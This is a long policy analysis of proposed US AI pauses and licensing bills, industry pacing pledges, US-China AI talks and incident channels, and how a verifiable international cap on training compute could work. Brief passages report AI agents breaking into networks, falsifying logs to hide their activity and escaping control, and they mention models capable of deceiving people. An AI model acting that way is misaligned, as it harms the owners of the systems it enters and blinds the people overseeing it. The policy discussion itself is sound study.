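On September 23 Senator Sanders and Representative Casar presented their bill to permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until Congress had created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reports.

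The ban might cover more than its name suggests. A summary quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human thinking, whereas most definitions require it to be far better than humans. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Amodei writes that current models are capable of significant deception. Some models that companies sell today might be illegal, depending on how regulators read the final wording.

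Sanders and Casar's bill would start an American pause without waiting for China, though it also directs the new department to seek international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, praised the two sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". People who think the danger is serious can therefore disagree about whether the United States should pause alone, and some are reluctant because of China.

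Six days later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The one-page accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

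The accord does not limit how fast capabilities grow. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. They did write that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

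The accord was partial progress for Amodei, since he had asked for outside evaluators two weeks earlier. But he wanted them to work inside each company with an employee's access so they could confirm whether the company was actually slowing down, which an auditor who only reviews its controls can't do.

The accord shows that the administration takes some dangers seriously. The signatories named cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it. Officials can worry about all of these without expecting AI to kill everyone. Because the accord requires the government to give up almost nothing, a president could have signed it whether he or she feared China, dismissed the risk of extinction or wanted the investment boom to continue. It therefore does little to show which of the three explanations is right.

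### The midterms and Trump's guardrails

In the elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. The poll combined the two issues, and much of the anger about data centers was over electricity and water, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would support a pause.

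Three days after the vote, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on them. In September he had been calling the warnings about extinction a hoax. No important new evidence on the risk had appeared since then, so the election result is a more likely reason for his softer tone.

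His condition is the closest he came to stating the security explanation. Taken literally, it would permit any safeguard that left the United States ahead, level or only slightly behind, but he probably didn't choose the words that carefully. In the same interview he played down the risk of extinction, so he might see even a rule that met his condition as pointless.

Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions. He was right that China did not limit development, but it has required assessments for public chatbots since 2023. A president who thinks his rival has no rules at all will overestimate how much American rules would set the United States back.

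Later that month more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lau and colleagues report that the members want to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become Speaker in January, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their powers. That dispute, which is unrelated to China or extinction risk, could delay any AI law.

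### The week of November 30

On Monday, November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published an essay asking for limits. Amodei wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei said it might lengthen this over time, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

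In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the driver to stop, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. If Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, which he calls an optimistic number, the waits it is offering would add up to 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, since Anthropic could keep using the previous model for research while it waited.

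Anthropic also said it would extend its delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model if it was not satisfied by January. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) overstates the delay by reporting that the company was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

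Anthropic's choices are evidence that believing the warnings is not enough to make someone stop, at least when nobody else has to. Its chief executive plainly believes that the danger is serious, yet he gave up only weeks while asking Congress to make everyone give up months. Fear of competitors explains some of that gap, since a rule that binds every company would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Money may explain some of it too. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier in November, and Global News notes the pressure from investors to keep releasing better models.

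Amodei's third reason is that he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The claim matters a great deal to Amodei's position, because if it is wrong, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

There is also reason to doubt how much regulation Anthropic wants. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to block the release of a dangerous model. The November proposals were tougher. Anthropic may have changed its position after the criticism, or it may lobby for less in private than Amodei asks for in public.

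Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), they wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at "a competitive disadvantage". Two rival states face the same problem, but American companies have a government above them that could solve it by passing a law.

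Other companies showed no sign of slowing. On Tuesday Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone, including developers in China, can download and modify. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it, so models already released this way would remain available during a later pause.

On Wednesday Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and demanded a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. His statement had no legal effect because only the president can declare such an emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders said AI might turn out well even without safeguards from Congress, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). That argument doesn't require him to believe extinction is likely. He plans to reintroduce his bill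 in January.

### Licenses, speed limits and pauses

Several other bills would give the government power over advanced AI, but most of them would not pause its development. A release license determines whether a company may offer the public a model it has already trained. A company that was refused a license could keep training better models in private, which a pause would prevent.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main powers for the government | Type of limit |
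|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; halt advanced AI until a new department writes rules | Ban and pause, then licensing |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Test models before use; limit how fast capabilities grow | Pacing and control of releases |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Approve or refuse each release | Licensing |
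| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Require outside evaluations; block dangerous models | Audits, with power to intervene |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Review models before companies deploy them | Licensing |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The administration has also grown firmer about outside checks. Its SI Force, a White House group, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety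 auditors.

The original FRONTIER Act came closer to a pause in one respect. WLRN reports that it would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a suspension would apply to one company while its competitors carried on. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed reviews by the Energy Department before the alarm of 2026. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the department could nationalize a model if it thought certain disasters were likely enough. The magazine objects that fewer people would advance the technology if the government could take over any model that worked too well. This objection is economic and does not depend on China.

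Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could make companies set and obey limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so companies could not avoid the rules by keeping a model secret.

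A limit on growth could become a pause if officials set it close to zero. But Congress can give officials the power to slow AI without being able to make them use it. They would answer to the president, and a president who considered the danger a hoax would have little reason to set a strict limit.

The sponsors of these five bills take the danger seriously, but all except Sanders and Casar preferred tests, licenses or speed limits to a general halt. Many legislators want to keep the American lead, as the new House caucus says openly, and Moran argues in an op-ed that safeguards should still let the country move fast. The security explanation therefore probably fits these lawmakers better than it fits Trump, though some of them may have chosen what they thought could pass.

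The White House's requests to Congress are more consistent with disbelief in the risk. According to AP, it asked in March 2026 for laws to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, and none of these requests concerned loss of human control.

Any of these bills would need support from both parties. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, including about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December. Hashim and colleagues also worry about its timetable. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months.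 If the act became law in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, about a month before Trump is due to leave office.

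## What the two governments have agreed on AI risk, 2023 to December 2026

A US law would not stop Chinese developers, so slowing AI development in both countries would take an agreement between their governments. The two governments have talked about the dangers of AI on and off since November 2023. They have agreed on some principles, a series of talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has promised to limit how capable its AI becomes.

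### Declarations and talks, 2023 and 2024

On November 1, 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that people might have trouble controlling them. They agreed to study these risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. These commitments did not require any government to stop training models. China gave up nothing by signing, so its endorsement of the warning about loss of control is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

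Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules and protested against American technology restrictions. The ministry named economic planners, internet regulators and technology officials among those present, but nobody from either country's armed forces. The two sides made no specific promises and held no second round before Biden left office.

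In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese government's summary included the same point. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

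The nuclear statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to detect an incoming attack, choose targets or recommend a response, and a leader with ten minutes to act on a machine's warning may not really be in control. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want. The United States had already adopted the rule in 2022, and a Chinese leader has little reason to hand such a decision to a computer. Neither country can check that the other complies, because that would require access to the other's most secret military procedures.

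Xi also attacked American export controls at the Lima meeting, as his officials had done in Geneva. Beijing evidently sees AI safety and access to chips as connected, while Washington has tried to discuss safety without lifting the controls.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, but the two sides described its purpose differently. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported. A Fudan University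 commentary (2026) described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. But Asia Times (2026) reported in July that other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its controls anyway.

AI became part of the trade negotiations. On September 20, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss economic and trade issues. The official Chinese report of the meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade talks. Trade negotiators can offer a concession on tariffs in return for one on safety, which the diplomats in Geneva could not easily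 do. But these negotiators are not specialists in frontier models, and a dispute over farm purchases could delay work on runaway AI agents.

Bessent said after the New York meeting that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents. Trump lowered expectations before his summit with Xi on September 24, writing that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claiming that China took the same position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". An American official told the newspaper that this reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. This second-hand claim goes further than anything Xi has said in public.

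Both governments published their accounts of the summit on September 26. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives almost the same account, except that only the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both countries had agreed to use that term.

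| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "Artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Role of international bodies | No drift toward "global governance" | A central role for the United Nations |
| General safeguards, Shenzhen | The presidents agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi called for closer coordination and human control |
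| Military AI, Shenzhen | The presidents agreed to keep humans involved | No written statement of an agreement |

Days before the summit, Bessent had said the name would be the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", so the American name probably changed to suit Trump. The difference could matter in a negotiation, because if American officials proposed a limit on "super intelligence", their Chinese counterparts would first have to ask which systems that meant.

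The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the joint announcement, Guo called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI and asked for a bigger UN role (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

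Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He wanted to keep American work separate from China's because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the simplest form of the security explanation, but he was talking about sharing technology, which would help China catch up. Nobody had offered him a pause that both sides would keep, which would leave the American lead in place.

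### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the aims of the next meeting in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech also included a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. The administration's latest chip restrictions took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, and the next day Bessent insisted again that American laboratories keep their lead.

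In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination "to guard against safety risks" and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Back in Washington the next day, Trump joked that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super" and announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

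KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Xinhua's account, as relayed by Global Times, Xi describes what the two countries should do, which does not amount to an agreement.

Even so, Trump's tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI where it was. Guardrails shared with China would not put the United States behind, so if China was his main fear, he might well prefer them to rules that applied only to the United States. He was also under pressure at home from the election results and from technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Because the agreement had no contents, he could also easily announce it whatever he thought of the danger.

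Bessent described a more specific result the same day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin that week and issued a "Declaration Toward Peace" with him, where they could have recorded the agreement.

The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in different ways. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted by The Straits Times. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the attack satisfies the later version because a human launched it, but it breaks the earlier one if choosing a target counts as a military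 decision. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly in order to decide faster than its enemies. A rule that makes officers wait for a human decision would reduce that advantage, so a precise version of the Shenzhen understanding would constrain both armed forces more than the Lima statement did.

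The exchange due by November seems to have consisted only of the two presidents discussing AI. There is no public sign that officials met separately that month. The Korea Times had taken the White House's deadline to mean the Trump-Xi meeting itself, so Washington could say it kept to the schedule. But neither government has published any of the testing methods that Bessent hoped to exchange, or announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

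### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American computers and have to decide whether Washington ordered it. A quick message explaining that the attack was an accident and how to stop it could prevent retaliation.

The American government can't send that message until the company tells it what happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but it usually gives them 15 days. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity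 incidents within hours, but a company might not count an agent's misbehavior as such an incident if the damage was abroad. A company may also be slow to notice an incident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Triolo suggests a low threshold, which an agent could meet by gaining unauthorized access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In the Shanghai example, Triolo's threshold would require a warning as soon as the agent got in, while Chan's might not require one until the hospital shut down. The low threshold gives the other side time to act, but it would also produce far more notices, each revealing a weakness to a rival.

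Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has said what it would count as an incident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A government is unlikely to give notice of its own attack, so the channel would mainly be used for accidents that look like attacks. A dishonest government could also describe an attack as an accident, so the recipient would need some way to tell the difference.

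Each side would need named people who can answer at any hour and understand the technical details. Triolo thinks they could work in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. He has reason to be cautious, because Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

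Protecting secrets is probably the hardest part. Chinese engineers would need to know which systems the agent had reached and how to shut it out. They would also want to know how it got in, but a full answer could teach Chinese hackers a new method of attack. The hospital would not want American experts looking through its network. The two governments could agree on a standard notice that describes the harm and the remedy but not how the model works. That would protect the sender but make its explanation harder to believe. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

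### Whether this brings a pause closer

Nothing the two governments have agreed so far restricts either from building better AI. One interpretation is that rivals cooperate only when doing so puts neither at a disadvantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be near the most that relations between the two countries allow. A pause would require the United States to stop while it is ahead and China to stop while it is behind, and neither has accepted anything close to that.

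A government can also benefit from talks without wanting an agreement. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks the Chinese Communist Party's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Trump gets achievements to announce. If that is all the two leaders want, the dialogue could continue for years without making a pause more likely.

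This reading describes the record well, but the record can't show whether either government would reject a limit on AI on good terms, because the two have never discussed one. Trump ruled out limits before the September summit began, and Xi did not publicly propose any.

The more hopeful view is that small agreements build the trust a pause would need. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire himself says dialogue could build confidence. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they agreed to the partial test ban. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the fear it caused may explain the test ban better than the hotline does.

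An incident channel could build trust because an honest warning embarrasses the sender. If Washington admitted several times that American agents had broken into Chinese systems, Beijing would have some reason to believe its other statements. In a stag hunt, each side must be confident enough that its rival will pause, and a history of honest warnings could add to that confidence. But a government that planned to cheat on a pause would still want to warn its rival about a runaway agent, since the warning might prevent a war. Honesty about accidents is therefore weak evidence about whether a government is hiding a training run.

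The channel may do more to change what leaders believe about the danger. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, according to The Express Tribune. Trump has dismissed warnings from company heads as self-serving, and Chinese officials have accused American critics of spreading fear. Both sides would find it harder to dismiss a series of reports from their own officials, confirmed by the rival government, about agents that escaped control. Such reports could persuade a leader that a pause would prevent more harm, which trust in the rival alone cannot do. But if officials contained every incident quickly, the reports could instead persuade them that the danger was manageable.

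## Terms on which a rival could accept a pause

A government that distrusts its rival can still slow down if it is far enough ahead. Under Amodei's September plan, democracies may slow by no more than the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* If they slowed by more, Amodei argues, the Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Slowing further would require China's agreement, and China would have its own terms.

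### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead run from three months to a year and a half, partly because they measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | Public release dates of American and Chinese models | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, plus the time American models spend in-house before release | About 9 months |
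| UK AI Security Institute | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, June 2025 | General judgment | 3 to 6 months |
| Demis Hassabis of Google, January 2026 | General judgment | 6 months |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | Time a Chinese company takes to match the best new American model | 6 to 18 months |
| Trump, September 2026 | Not stated | About 1 year |

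Epoch's figure probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap between open and closed models is another rough measure, because Chinese developers mostly publish models that anyone can download and American developers mostly don't. By that measure, the best Chinese models are "only a few months" behind, according to MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*.

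The judgments by Sacks, Hassabis and Sheehan come from PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, which checked a claim Trump made three times in January 2026. Trump's later figure of one year is within Sheehan's range, but Trump did not explain how he got it.

Some comparisons can't be turned into months. MyJoyOnline cites Stanford researchers who found that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. How long a lead that is depends on how fast scores are rising, and scores tend to bunch together when every leading model does well on a test.

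Bauschard's more basic objection is that Amodei never says what the United States must lead in. America could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by letting China attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect. Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as AI, so a slightly better model would not by itself let China dominate anyone.

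This weakens the claim that losing the lead for a month would be a disaster. But it is less reassuring to someone who expects AI to start improving itself, because even a short lead could then quickly grow into a large one.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed, while the rival carries on as before. Each month the rival makes a month's progress and the leader makes only *f*, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *f*. The lead therefore lasts

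*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

If the leader is six months ahead and slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 12 months. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress, so it has delayed its development by six months, the same as its original lead. At three-quarters speed the rival catches up after 24 months, and with a complete halt it catches up after six, but the delay is six months in both cases.

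Suppose American companies would have built a dangerous system in January 2028 and Chinese companies in July 2028. However much the American companies slow down, the Chinese companies still build theirs in July. The United States can therefore delay the first dangerous system by at most six months, and delaying it that long would leave the country with no lead. A government that insisted on keeping a three-month lead could delay it by only three months.

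A six-month lead can't provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Trump's one-year lead would just reach the lower end. Amodei expects a longer lead later, because he thinks that stopping chip smuggling, remote access to data centers and the theft of model weights could widen it over the next three to five years, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. Most of that extra lead would come too late to help with the swarm of AI agents that he feared within 6 to 12 months.

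The measures Amodei has proposed so far would use up only part of the US lead. Lifland estimates the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait before new models help build their successors, starting in January 2027. In the median case, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. All of these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period without China and probably stay ahead, though it would gain much less time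 than he wants.

### When the rival copies the leader

The formula assumes that Chinese developers would go just as fast if American ones slowed down. In practice they learn a lot from American models, by training on their outputs and by reusing methods that American companies have already paid to test. Call the share of the rival's speed that depends on the leader's speed *c*. When the leader slows to *f*, the rival's speed falls from 1 to 1 − *c* × (1 − *f*), and the lead lasts

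*L* / [(1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*)] months.

The delay gained is now *L* / (1 − *c*), which is longer than the lead. The results for a six-month lead and a leader working at half speed are as follows.

| Share of rival's speed that depends on the leader (*c*) | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
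| 75% | 48 months | 24 months |

Nobody has measured *c*. The closest thing to an estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, and IFP calculates that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that gap by distilling American models. If copying also provides half of China's current speed, a six-month lead could allow a year's delay. But the share of the gap that copying has closed may differ from the share of current progress that depends on it. Chinese companies could also keep learning for a while from American models already on the market, so they would not slow down at once.

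ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power would use up much of their lead but not all of it. One reason is that each step forward in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of it sets a company back less than one might expect. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling yields the same amount of progress, IFP's 13 months works out to a little over three months per doubling. American companies that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead, provided the past relationship between computing power and capability holds.

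American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data harvested this way by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. When a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's machine, the customer can record every step, even if the company hides the model's reasoning.

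Stopping China from copying American AI would change how long the United States could pause alone by less than supporters might hope. China would fall further behind, perhaps toward the 13 months that IFP calculates, but an American slowdown would no longer slow it, because its remaining progress would be its own. With a 13-month lead and no copying, the United States could pause for 13 months before China caught up. It could pause for just as long with a lead of six and a half months if half of China's speed depended on American progress. On these figures, the most the United States could gain alone is a little over a year, well short of the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

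### A pause that both sides keep

A longer pause would need an agreement, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training large models on small, scattered groups of chips, for example, would make verification harder. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

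A limit on scale has to be a number that inspectors can check. Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report runs to the US government. A thousand Nvidia H200s at 40 percent of top speed would reach the limit in about a month.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways to check compliance, both with and without the other side's help. Without it, satellites can photograph large data centers and detect their heat, and intelligence agencies can look for unusual electricity use or chip purchases. A site with 100,000 H200s would be hard to hide because it would draw roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. A site with 1,000 chips would be easier to hide, since it needs only about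 as much power as a big office building.

With cooperation, inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and later check that each one is where its owner says it is. This is easier than tracking most military goods because very few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors could also ask a company to save copies of a model at intervals during training. They would then pick a stretch of the training at random, repeat it on their own machines and check that the result matches. A company that lied about what it had trained would have to fake records for every stretch, since it could not know which one the inspectors would choose.

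Telling forbidden training from ordinary business is harder, because a data center that runs models for customers uses the same chips as one that trains a new model. Training a very large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, so inspectors might limit the connections between groups of chips. Owners would object to inspectors seeing customers' data or military work, and both governments would suspect the inspectors of spying, as Khrushchev did in the test ban talks.

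Hidden sites are a serious weakness, especially at the start. PolitiFact notes that American authorities have caught people smuggling advanced chips into China, so nobody has a complete list of the chips there. A hidden site with 1,000 H200s could break the limit in a month, but would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors could therefore prevent the largest training runs by finding the large sites, even if they missed some hidden chips.

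More efficient algorithms are a bigger threat to a long pause. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ seven years from now. A company could then train it without breaking the limit. Chip shortages have already pushed Chinese companies to work on efficiency. Brookings describes their heavy use of "mixture-of-experts" models, which need less computing power because they run only part of the network for each piece of text. ChinaTalk doubts that companies short of chips discover more of these methods than better-supplied ones, which can run more experiments. But the limit would fail whichever country made the discoveries.

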